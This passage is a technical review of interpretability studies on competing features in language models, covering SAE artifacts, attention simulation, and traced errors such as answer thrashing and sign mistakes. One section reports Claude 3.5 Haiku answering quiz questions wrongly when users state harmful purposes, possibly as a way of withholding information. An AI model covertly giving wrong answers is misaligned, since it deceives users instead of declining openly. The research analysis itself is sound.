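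Harshavardhan recorded SAE feature activations at the last token of each question, in every second layer from 0 to 24. At each layer, Harshavardhan kept 300 features with a mean activation above 0.01 and computed the correlation between each pair across the questions. The rivalry score is the 5th percentile of these correlations, so a more negative score means more rivalry.

Uncertain questions had the more negative score at most layers, but the difference was significant at only two of the 13, layer 0 (p = 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶) and layer 12 (p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵). These p-values are too small, because the test treats every pair of features as an independent observation. Three hundred features form 44,850 pairs, but each feature belongs to 299 of them, and all the correlations in a group come from the same 200 questions. The test also compares the whole distributions of correlations, so a shift among nearly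 uncorrelated pairs could make the result significant. Shuffling the questions between the two groups many times and recomputing the score each time would be a fairer test.

### What a negative correlation can mean

Features that are rarely active together correlate negatively even if neither affects the other. Suppose 50 of 200 questions are about film directors and another 50 are about composers, and each topic has a feature that is 1 on its own questions and 0 on the rest. The correlation between the two features is −0.33. In general, if two on/off features are each active on a share p of the prompts and never together, then

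correlation = −p / (1 − p)

The two groups of questions probably differ in topic. Harshavardhan says the split holds domain and question format constant, but also reports a difference in what the questions cover. Low-entropy questions tend to be about well-known facts, such as the capitals of major countries, while high-entropy ones tend to be about the directors of rare films and the composers of little-known works. A different mix of templates would change the correlations whether or not the model was uncertain. Comparing certain and uncertain questions within each template would remove this problem.

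Correlations can also miss competition. If questions about Australia's capital activate one feature for Canberra and another for Sydney, the two features promote different answers but correlate positively, because both are active on those questions and inactive on the rest. Harshavardhan hypothesizes that competing concepts activate together and suppress one another. That would produce a negative correlation only if the suppression were strong enough to outweigh the effect of their shared cause.

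### Whether layer 0 comes before attention

The study uses Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Layer 0 in this collection is the first transformer block after the embedding, and the residual stream SAEs take their input after that block's MLP (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). By then, the last token has already attended to the rest of the question once. Harshavardhan mistakenly places layer 0 before any attention or MLP processing, and finds the result there particularly interesting for that reason.

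PopQA's templates end in a question mark. If every prompt ends in the same token, the last position starts with the same vector, so before attention each feature would have the same activation on all 400 questions and there would probably be no correlations to measure. After one attention layer, the last position can carry information about the words of the question, so wording is a more likely explanation for the difference at layer 0 than uncertainty about the answer.

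### Negative correlations that come from the SAE

An SAE can also make features appear to compete when they don't compete in the model. The simplest case is the TopK autoencoder, which keeps the K largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. If K = 2 and three features have activations of 5, 4 and 3, the third is set to zero. If a researcher subtracts the first feature from the residual stream and runs the SAE again, the third becomes active, as if the first had been suppressing it.

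Gemma Scope avoids this problem because each feature has its own threshold and the number of active features can vary. But Harshavardhan's formula for the activations uses a plain ReLU instead of these thresholds. If the code follows the formula, features that should be off count as weakly active.

SAEs are trained to use few features per token, which can switch one feature off when another comes on. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an example from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One SAE latent is active on most words that start with S, but on "short" it is off and a latent for that word is on instead. The direction of the "short" latent includes a small "starts with S" component. When the researchers removed that component, ablating the latent no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. The model still represented the first letter,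 but the SAE had merged it into a more specific latent. The researchers call this merging feature absorption.

The sparsity penalty is lower when a single latent represents two features that are active together. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, both active at 1. Reconstructing their sum takes a total activation of 2 with one latent for each feature, but only 1.41 with a single latent that points halfway between them.

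Absorption can reverse the sign of a correlation. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy models, one concept is present on 25% of inputs, and a second is present on 5%, always together with the first, so the correlation between them is +0.40. The trained SAE has one latent for inputs with both concepts and another for inputs with only the first. These latents are never active together, and their correlation is −0.11. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including those in Gemma Scope, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

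Feature splitting is a related effect in which several narrower latents replace a general one. For instance, one Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for tokens starting with "l" and with "L". Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another is. So even if a model represented both "base64" and "digits in base64", an optimal SAE would not learn them as a general feature and a special case of it.

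The proof covers an idealised SAE with no limits on its encoder. Dorrell found that real SAEs meet the resulting conditions on their training data but increasingly fail them on less similar data. This is a further concern for the Feature Rivalry study, because Google trained the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on the base model and Harshavardhan applied them to the instruction-tuned one.

The latents most easily mistaken for competing features are pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If that quantity follows a normal distribution around zero, the two latents have a correlation of −0.47, although they represent a single number. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that most latents active on more than 30% of tokens have such a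 partner. The SAE creates the split into two latents, but the underlying directions belong to the model. When the researchers removed the directions of frequently active latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no frequently active latents.

The combined activation of one of these pairs, in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions, and ablating the pair lowers the entropy. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the normalisation, so the pair seems to work mainly by changing the divisor that all features share. A search for negative correlations that accompany high entropy could easily pick up a pair like this, even though its two features don't represent competing answers.

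### Steering from one rival to the other

Harshavardhan also tested whether rival features affect the model's answers by steering it at layer 10, where the two groups' rivalry scores differed most, though not significantly. For each of the 20 most negatively correlated pairs, Harshavardhan subtracted one feature's decoder direction from the other's, scaled the result to length one, and added a multiple of it to the residual stream at the last token. At a multiple of 5, this changed an average of 10 of the answers to 50 uncertain questions (20%), compared with 7 (14%) for a random direction.

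The rival direction did better than the random one in 15 of the 20 pairs. If the direction made no difference and the pairs were independent, the probability of a result at least this good would be about 0.02. At a multiple of 10, the rival direction did better in 14 pairs, and the corresponding probability is about 0.06. Pairs that share features or questions aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than these probabilities imply.

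A random direction is also a weak control. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes toward activations the model itself produces than to changes in random directions. SAE directions come from such activations, so steering along the difference between any two features might change more answers than steering in a random direction. The steering study did not test this with pairs of features that aren't rivals but are active about as often. In its appendix, more strongly correlated pairs also did not have clearly larger effects. This is only weak evidence against rivalry, because all 20 pairs came from the extreme end of the range.

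Even with a better control, a changed answer might not be a switch from one rival answer to the other. Harshavardhan counts any change and uses questions chosen because the model's answers vary. Steering might replace one wrong director with another, even if neither is related to the two features.

Sun and colleagues used a stricter test on latents that point in opposite directions. They steered Gemma 2 2B toward one latent or the other and asked a language model which latent the continuation matched, based on passages from the same prompt that had activated each one. They counted how many changes went in the right direction. For several pairs in the middle layers, steering reliably moved the text toward the intended concept.

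The concepts each pair separated varied from prompt to prompt. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The judge called 2–5% of continuations unclear when it saw examples from the same text, but 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. A researcher who labelled such a pair from a few examples could therefore misidentify the competing concepts. The test shows that the direction influences what the model writes about, but moving along a single direction can't show that one concept suppresses another.

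### Predicting whether an answer is correct

The study's last experiment gives each question its own rivalry score. A correlation needs many prompts, so Harshavardhan instead computes the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of each pair of the 50 most active features, and takes the 5th percentile as the score. The score predicted whether the model's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.689, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The probability of the model's top token, which is simpler to compute, reached an AUROC of 0.808.

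This score measures overlap between directions, and it can leave out pairs that the correlations identify. Two features that are never active together may be strong rivals according to the correlations, but they can't both be among the 50 most active features on the same question. The score therefore doesn't test whether the rivals from the first experiment predict errors.

The choice of questions also makes prediction easier. All 400 come from the high-entropy and low-entropy groups, with none in between, so anything that distinguishes famous subjects from obscure ones should help predict correctness. The known-entity and unknown-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 could do this without any competition between answers. Harshavardhan doesn't test whether the rivalry score improves predictions when combined with the top token's probability.

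### Simulated competition for attention

A model's weights can show how features might compete without any prompts, which avoids the problem of features that merely occur on different texts. Liu and Deng use this approach for attention. They treat each SAE feature's decoder direction as if it were the whole residual stream at a position and compute its query and key in every head of the next layer. The score between features i and j is

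score = (query of i · key of j) / √d

where d is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys.

For each query feature, they apply a softmax over the keys of every feature in the dictionary, as if all of them were competing for its attention. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten favourite keys receive more than 95% of its attention. A key hub is a feature that receives an average of more than 25% from the ten queries that favour it most. These are the average shares across layers:

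| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

The shares depend on the cut-offs. Lowering the one for key hubs from 25% to 5% raises their share in Gemma-2-9B to 27%.

Liu and Deng then removed some of these features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on real prompts. As a control, they removed another SAE feature that was active at the same position in the same prompt and had a decoder direction of similar length, but was neither a specialist nor a hub. The Feature Rivalry study lacks this kind of control. Removing the specialist or hub changed attention more than removing the control in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and role. For key hubs, the absolute change was small, typically about 0.001 in the average attention from later positions.

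They caution that the simulation is stricter than a real run, because it includes every feature in the dictionary, while perhaps a few hundred are active in a real run. Suppose one key has a score of 5 and all the others have 0. That key gets 0.9% of the attention when it competes with 16,383 others, but 43% when it competes with 199. The Llama dictionary is twice as large as the Gemma ones, which may partly explain its lower shares. The Llama dictionary may also split more concepts across several features, each with only part of the original score.

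The simulation overstates each feature's influence on attention because it scales the feature up to the length of a full normalised stream, whereas in a real run all the active features share that length. A real head also divides its attention among token positions, and the key at each position combines the contributions of many features. The simulation is therefore best at finding features that can steer attention, and it can't show which of them compete on a given text.

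## Wrong and mixed answers traced to competing features

Researchers also study competition by starting with a question that a model gets wrong. They find the features or layers that favoured the wrong answer, then change them to see whether the model then answers correctly. The evidence ranges from a single published transcript to more than 1,500 solutions with a wrong sign, and it involves several kinds of competition.

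### Quiz answers and harmful intent

In another of its informal *Circuits Updates*, from November 2025, Anthropic examined why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong quiz answers when the user states a harmful purpose. The researchers paired each of 129 two-option questions with a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm. Haiku answered every question correctly without the statements, but only 62 (48.1%) with them.

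Haiku normally answers multiple-choice questions with attention heads that find the right option and copy its letter. A query feature for needing to answer a multiple-choice question combines with "correct answer" key features on the right option to increase these heads' attention scores for it.

To check whether the harmful statement had changed which option the model represents as correct, the researchers added up the activation of the "correct answer" feature over the tokens of each option. The total for the right option was lower than without the statement, but it was still higher than the total for the wrong option in about 93% of cases. The model therefore still distinguished the options in nearly all the questions, including many that it went on to get wrong.

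The heads gave the two options similar attention, often slightly more to the wrong one. If a late layer, such as the final MLP, had swapped the letter after the heads copied the right one, the heads would still have attended more to the right option.

This left the possibility that refusal features were disrupting the heads' attention. One feature, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect", stood out. On ordinary text, it is active when the assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. As a query feature, it interacts negatively with harm-detection features. In one of the answer-selecting heads, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs. The feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features.

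The refusal feature therefore doesn't act on correctness directly. It lowers the attention score of text that the model represents as harmful, and the right option is presumably more harmful because it would help the user. Suppose the right option has a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1, and the negative pair subtracts 2.5 wherever the harm-detection feature is active. If the head attends only to these two options, the softmax gives:

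| Situation | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Attention to right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful purpose | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Harmful purpose | 0.5 | 1 | 38% |
| Harmful purpose, "refuse and redirect" removed | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Harmful purpose, harm detection added to the wrong option | 0.5 | −1.5 | 88% |

Steering against "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93%, and the heads' attention shifted back toward the right option. The researchers got the same result when they changed only what some of the middle-layer heads read as their query. This query-only test is more informative because a refusal feature could also affect the answer by other routes, such as raising the logits of particular words. Raising the harm-detection feature on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%.

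In the reverse test, lowering the harm-detection feature on the right option didn't consistently restore the right answer, even though a pair's effect is proportional to both activations, so removing either feature should remove the effect. A likely reason, which Anthropic suggests, is that "refuse and redirect" forms negative pairs with several harm-related features. Lowering "refuse and redirect" weakens all of these pairs, while lowering one harm feature leaves the others in place. Anthropic also reports that "refuse and redirect" interacts with parts of the activations that the features don't capture.

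The figure of 3.4 standard deviations is weaker evidence than the steering. If the scores of random pairs follow a normal distribution, about one in 3,000 is at least that negative. A dictionary of a million features has a trillion possible pairs, so more than 300 million would reach that level by chance. The score helped to find a candidate, but the evidence that attention matters comes from the interventions on the heads' queries.

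An accuracy of 48.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. It would be near zero if the negative pair reliably reversed the model's choice. This accuracy and the similar attention to both options suggest that the heads mostly stopped favoring the right option, without strongly favoring the wrong one. The average accuracy can't prove this, because it would be about the same if the harmful statement completely reversed only half of the choices.

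Near-random answers also don't rule out that the model has learned to withhold information. If it always gave the wrong one of two options, a user could pick the other, so random answers reveal less than consistently wrong ones.

The competition here lowers one option's attention score, and the heads' softmax then gives the other option a larger share of attention. The base model, before Anthropic trained it as an assistant, got every question right even with the harmful statements, so the effect appeared during later training. Refusing and redirecting are useful in ordinary conversations, but the lower quiz accuracy may be unintended. Anthropic doesn't know whether later training created the mechanism or extended one the base model already had.

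The same mechanism may operate outside quizzes. The researchers found another negative pair, between "refuse and redirect" and a feature for users listing medical symptoms. Haiku typically responds to such users by declining to diagnose them and recommending a doctor. The researchers found a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and Haiku offered a template for a legitimate one. They present these examples as a starting point for further work.

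### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes "answer thrashing", in which the model keeps switching between two answers as it reasons. In the published transcript, the model is solving for the area S of a triangle and reaches the equation −½S = −12. It repeatedly works out that S is 24, then writes that the answer is 48. It notes the mistake several times but keeps making it. The final response derives 24 in one line and gives 48 as the answer in the next.

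This problem was mislabeled in training with the answer 48, so the model had received a higher reward for responding with 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with faulty labels. An attribution graph traced the answer "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was processing the problem, before it had calculated anything. The researchers also applied an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to a token in the problem statement. Its descriptions included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

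The most natural interpretation is that a memorised answer raises the logit of "48" while the calculation raises the logit of "24". Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the position in the text. The model usually gives the calculated number directly after a step such as (−12)(−2), but often gives the memorised one after words that announce a final answer. This pattern could arise without the "say 48" feature weakening the features that represent 24.

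The "say 48" feature is active before any "48" has appeared in the text, which is good evidence that the first error comes from memory. Later errors could also come from copying. Once the model has written "48" several times, attention heads that copy earlier text may raise its logit, so each error could make the next more likely. Copy-suppressing heads would counteract this, if Opus 4.6 has them.

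However, the evidence for this mechanism is an attribution graph and the oracle's descriptions for one published transcript, and Anthropic reports no ablation. To test whether the "say 48" feature causes the error, researchers could set it to zero while the model reads the problem and see whether the final answer becomes 24. They would also need to record the logit of "24". If only the logit of "48" fell, the two answers would be competing without one suppressing the other. If the logit of "24" or the features behind it also rose while the normalisation divisors were held fixed, the memorised answer would have been suppressing the calculated one.

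In the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts and is around 70% less frequent than it was in Opus 4.6. If the first figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was roughly 0.03%. Anthropic doesn't expect thrashing to occur at appreciable rates in real use. In most cases the model recovers and gives the right output, but it occasionally stops and returns an empty answer, such as an empty list.

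The later card also revises the explanation. Anthropic found thrashing on variable names in code and in other varied situations, so faulty answer labels can't be the only cause. It now suggests that memorised sequences of any kind can produce the effect. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page about the two examples in the card, describes one transcript where the model keeps writing "81.0 mW" although it has worked out that the answer is 405 or 810. In the other, the model writes "UseFieldNameByDefault" instead of the intended variable name, "UseDefaultIfEmpty".

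Features related to panic, frustration and admitting errors are often active during thrashing. Averaged over 40 examples from Mythos Preview, representations of negative emotions rose when the model first gave the wrong answer and returned to their usual level when it recovered. Because the rise began with the error, it looks more like a response to the error than its cause. The panic feature in Opus 4.6 was also active in many long passages of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress, so it isn't specific to a conflict between answers.

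### Comparing 9.8 and 9.11

A well-known error from 2024 also seemed to show irrelevant concepts overriding a calculation. Asked which number is larger, many language models chose 9.11 over 9.8. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used the error to demonstrate a tool for inspecting the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The tool showed active neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. Switching off such neurons corrected the answer.

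A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce* (2024) reported a similar repair. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no r's. The tool found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered that there are two.

These repairs show that the neurons affected the answers, but not what kind of competition was involved. The neurons might have directly raised the wrong answer's score, weakened features needed for the calculation, or changed where later heads attended. They might also have acted through a meaning that their labels don't capture. Removing other neurons with equally strong activations would have shown whether the particular concepts mattered.

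Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, returned to the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the error depended on the prompt's format. The model wrongly chose 9.11 when the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:", but chose 9.8 when the question was followed only by "Answer:". Copying attention activity at layer 10 from the successful format into the failing one corrected the answer, and copying it in the opposite direction produced the error. Copying it from the successful format at layer 9 or 11 did not correct the answer.

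The failing format's extra tokens don't seem to have caused the error by taking attention away from the numbers through shared normalisation. Format tokens did account for more of layer 10's attention output in the failing format (75.6%) than in the successful one (59.4%), but the error remained when Sandoval varied their share between 40% and 60%.

Sandoval proposes that features for the question format oppose features for comparing numbers. Two of the format features were 1.53 and 1.64 times as active when the model failed. That increase is compatible with the format features either favoring a different answer or suppressing the number features, but it could also reflect the presence of the labels "Q:" and "A:". Showing suppression would require reducing the format features' activity and measuring whether the number features become more active.

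Some of the details are also doubtful. Sandoval reports that any eight of layer 10's even-numbered heads correct the error, while odd-numbered heads never do. But Sandoval writes elsewhere that the repair needs all 32 heads, and in another place that each even-numbered head works alone. The numbering of heads within a layer is essentially arbitrary, so a perfect split between even and odd heads is more likely to be an artifact than a principle of how the model works.

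Sandoval's sample is also smaller than the reported 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials suggest. The model was set to choose its most likely token every time, so repeating one prompt adds almost no information. Sandoval tested five pairs of numbers, and only two produced the error. The intervention corrected the error for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11.

The other three pairs help in judging explanations of the error. A model that read the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers would also get 8.7 and 8.12 wrong, but this model compared them correctly in both formats. That result fits the idea that "9.11" has unusual associations, though the failure on 10.9 and 10.11 suggests that those associations aren't the whole explanation. Researchers can still reverse the error without knowing which features compete.

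### Wrong signs in long calculations

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied a much larger set of errors, in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the calculation correctly. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B calculates a determinant (a number obtained from a grid of numbers by adding and subtracting products) as 323 instead of 83 because of one wrong minus sign. In an earlier linear algebra benchmark, 270 of the 1,156 failures by ten frontier models were of this kind.

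The researchers tested five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on determinants and on integration by parts, a method from calculus that introduces a minus sign each time it is applied. They collected 1,528 solutions with sign errors and 1,725 correct solutions. They then replayed each solution up to the sign being studied and measured

sign lead = logit of the written sign − logit of the other sign

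This lead was small or negative through the middle of the network. It peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 70–100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, and for most correct signs as well. The errors therefore don't seem to come from a late layer overturning a correct sign computed earlier, although reading logits from the middle layers can miss information stored in another form.

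Direct logit attribution showed two kinds of late MLP layer, "amplifiers", which support whichever sign the model writes, and "stamps", which always support the same sign, even when the model writes the other one. Every stamp the researchers found in their selected layers supported minus, and the models wrote a wrong minus about twice as often as a wrong plus. The researchers suspect that this bias toward minus comes from text statistics, because writers mark negative numbers but usually leave positive ones unmarked.

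In Qwen, the clearest example of opposition, layers 75 and 78 push toward a minus sign regardless of which sign is correct. Even on determinants where the model correctly writes a plus, layer 75 reduces the plus sign's lead over minus by an average of 1.02 logits. The model gets these right because layer 77, which the researchers call a rescue layer, pushes strongly toward plus. When that push is too weak, the model writes a minus.

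Layer 75 pushes the sign toward minus, and layer 77 pushes it toward plus. It is less clear whether layer 77 also responds to layer 75. Layer 77 might favor plus because it uses independent evidence from the calculation, or because it detects layer 75's push toward minus and corrects it. Attribution gives the same scores in both cases. Changing layer 75's output and measuring the response in layer 77 would distinguish them, as in the experiments on self-repair.

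In Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, layer 79 amplifies both plus and minus. On determinants where the model writes a plus, the layer adds about 3 logits to the lead. Such a layer can turn a small lead into a large one, so a large final lead doesn't show that the competing answer had little support in earlier layers.

To test causation, Agarwal and colleagues removed the direction for the sign from the layers they had identified. Removing it from one layer usually had little effect. Removing it from five layers together reduced the wrong sign's lead by 4.25 logits in Llama and 2.52 in Qwen on new determinant problems, more than any of 40 random sets of five layers. They attribute the difference to compensation by the remaining layers. Some of the difference would occur without compensation because five small effects add up, so the test for compensation is whether the joint effect exceeds the sum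 of the separate ones.

They also steered the models away from minus. These are the shares of signs that changed on determinants at the strongest of three settings:

| Model | Minus in a wrong solution | Plus in a wrong solution | Minus in a correct solution | Plus in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 2% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 55% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
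| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 43% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 0% | 42% | 0% |

Random directions of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs across both tasks, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the effect. But the intervention removes minus signs whether or not they are correct. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen, it changed a larger share of the minus signs in correct solutions than in wrong ones. The direction therefore represents "write a minus", and the experiment revealed no separate feature for making a mistake.

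The results for Mistral and Llama only partly fit this account. Weakening support for minus shouldn't turn a plus into a minus, but it did in 55% of Mistral's and 43% of Llama's wrong solutions where the model had written a plus. The intervention must therefore do more in these models than weaken support for minus. The strongest setting may also push the activations outside their normal range, so the percentages don't measure how much the minus direction contributes in an ordinary run.

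Patching gave further evidence that errors and correct answers use the same mechanisms. When the researchers replaced a layer's activation in a wrong solution with its average from correct ones, they corrected almost none of the errors. At the stamp layers, the two activations are nearly the same. A search for components active only during errors would therefore miss these layers, even though they contribute to the mistakes.

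The Phi-4 results show why a failed intervention can't rule out competition. The sign's lead also peaks late in this model, but contributions to it are spread over about 15 layers, and the typical lead in determinant errors is 17.8 logits. Replacing the outputs of the 15 layers that contributed most with averages reduced the lead by only 1.34 logits. Steering changed 6 of 173 wrong minus signs on determinants and 4 of 108 on integration by parts. Before the final tests, the researchers predicted that the intervention would have little effect on Phi-4.

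### Answers that mix two candidates

In all of these cases the model gives a wrong answer or alternates between two. None of these studies uses interventions to trace how a true blend arises, in which parts of two answers end up in a single output. In the quiz study, the closest thing to a blend is that an attention head that divides its attention equally between two options writes the average of what it reads from both, but the model still has to choose one letter.

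Sandoval's readout from layer 25 shows something similar before the output. In the failing format, the most likely token at that layer was "both", with a probability of 36.5%, while the "9" that begins "9.8" had 0.3%. By the end of the network, the answer was 9.11. Sandoval also mixed the two internal states by copying whole layers from the successful format into the failing one, but the model produced fragments of code and web addresses instead of a mixture of the two answers.

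Blends are easier to produce in answers that span several tokens, because the model chooses each token separately. Suppose two two-part names, A and B, are competing, and the model has a 60% chance of choosing each part from A and a 40% chance of choosing it from B. If the choices were independent, the model would mix the names 48% of the time. In practice, each choice depends on the tokens already written, so choosing the first part of a name usually makes the matching second part much more likely.

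This protection is weakest when two answers begin the same way. Both variable names in the example from Mythos Preview start with "Use", and once the model has written that, the text fits both equally well. A memorised continuation could then take over without suppressing the intended name. The figure "81.0" also has the same digits as 810, a value the model had calculated, so it might combine a calculated number with a memorised format, though the match could equally be a coincidence.

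Intervening at the token where the answer switches could help show which explanation is right. If the features support different next tokens, removing those for the memorised name should lower the logit of that name's next token and leave the logit of the intended token unchanged. If the cause is interference, as in the toy network where two active features make a third be read as active, removing either of the two should mean the third is no longer read as active.
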